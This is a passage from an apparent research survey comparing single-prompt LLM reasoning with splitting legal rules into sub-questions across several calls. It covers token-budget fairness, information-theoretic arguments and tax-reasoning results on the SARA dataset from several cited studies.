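A fair comparison also gives both methods the same knowledge of the rule. Whoever writes the sub-questions often adds definitions that the rule leaves out, and a direct prompt could include the same definitions. Access to code is the hardest to equalise, because external decomposition uses code to compute the verdict. But code that works out dates and amounts, like JevAct's, is separate from the formula that combines the answers, and its results can go into either prompt.

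*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compares a single model with a team of models and matches them only on the tokens they write, including hidden reasoning. The single model read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so matching total tokens would mostly penalise the team for reading the same instructions several times. For a company choosing between two systems, the bill may matter more, and it includes the repeated reading.

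Under a fixed token budget, more calls also leave fewer tokens for reasoning in each. *PACE* (2026) gives the number left per call as (B − KC) / K, where K calls share B tokens in a single round and each uses C tokens for instructions and repeated text. With 2,000 tokens and an overhead of 100 per call, a single call has 1,900 for reasoning, while each of five calls has 300. That is plenty for a question about where Dustin lives, but may not be enough for one about whether his contacts with Oregon are sufficient.

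### Equal budgets for reasoning

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single model call with several systems that split the work across calls, giving each the same number of reasoning tokens. Each question required several facts, and the models came from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. The system most similar to splitting a rule into simple questions divided each question into roughly independent parts, which separate calls answered in parallel. With 500 tokens, the single call averaged 39.0% accuracy and this system 34.2%. With 100 tokens, the single call averaged 29.0% and this system 32.2%, but that budget left hardly any room for reasoning in either. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single call was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

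Tran and Kiela also argue on theoretical grounds that a perfect reader of the full text would do at least as well as a perfect reader of the messages that the separate calls pass on. The messages come from the text, so they can't contain more information about the right answer than the text does. In symbols, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where Y is the right answer, C the full text, M the messages, and I the amount of information one thing gives about another. In external decomposition the messages are extremely short. Unless the program keeps the probabilities, the formula treats a "yes" that the model was 55% sure of the same as one it was 99% sure of.

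Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts. Tran and Kiela predict that splitting becomes competitive on such texts, which would apply to a case file of several hundred pages but not to a paragraph about a car crash. They also found that a single call to Gemini often used far fewer reasoning tokens than its budget allowed, while a split system with the same budget wrote out more reasoning over its several calls. Studies should therefore count the tokens each system actually uses.

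Two studies come closer to written rules by using SARA, a set of invented cases under nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. In *Imprompt*, Wu, Yang and Murali (2026) wrote the sections as programs whose steps are questions to a model, and tested them on 276 yes/no cases. In one version, the model received the whole program in a single prompt. In the other, software ran the program, asking the model one question at a time and choosing the next branch itself. The stepwise version was more accurate and used fewer tokens, so extra computation can't explain its lead. Because both versions used the same program, the comparison tests the effect of having software carry out the steps, but not the effect of splitting the rule.

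The other study's results point mostly the opposite way. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used the 100 SARA cases that ask how much tax someone owes. A model either worked out the amount directly or translated the statutes and the facts into a logic program, which a solver then ran. If the program failed to run, the system gave no answer. As a further control, the researchers asked for the direct answer twice and kept it only if both attempts agreed. The table shows how many of the 100 cases were answered correctly and incorrectly. The rest received no answer.

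| Model | Direct | Direct twice | Logic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 right, 78 wrong | 16 right, 15 wrong | 11 right, 43 wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 74 right, 26 wrong | 66 right, 12 wrong | 38 right, 10 wrong |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 right, 52 wrong | 42 right, 13 wrong | 39 right, 31 wrong |
| o3 (reasoning) | 56 right, 44 wrong | 41 right, 17 wrong | 75 right, 15 wrong |
| GPT-5 | 76 right, 24 wrong | 73 right, 9 wrong | 53 right, 13 wrong |

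Only o3 got more cases right with a program. The programs reduced wrong answers for every model in the table, which matters when a mistake on a tax return leads to a penalty. But for GPT-5, asking twice gave fewer wrong answers than the program and 20 more right ones. This control shows that the program is not the only way to make GPT-5 cautious.

To write these programs, the model had to translate the statutes again for every case and could make new mistakes each time, which doesn't happen with a compiled policy. In another version, Jurayj and colleagues supplied expert translations of the statutes and five similar solved cases, so the model only had to translate the facts. Performance improved greatly, and the ordinary chat models did better than the reasoning models. The models didn't receive the five solved cases when they were prompted directly, so part of the improvement may come from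 the examples.
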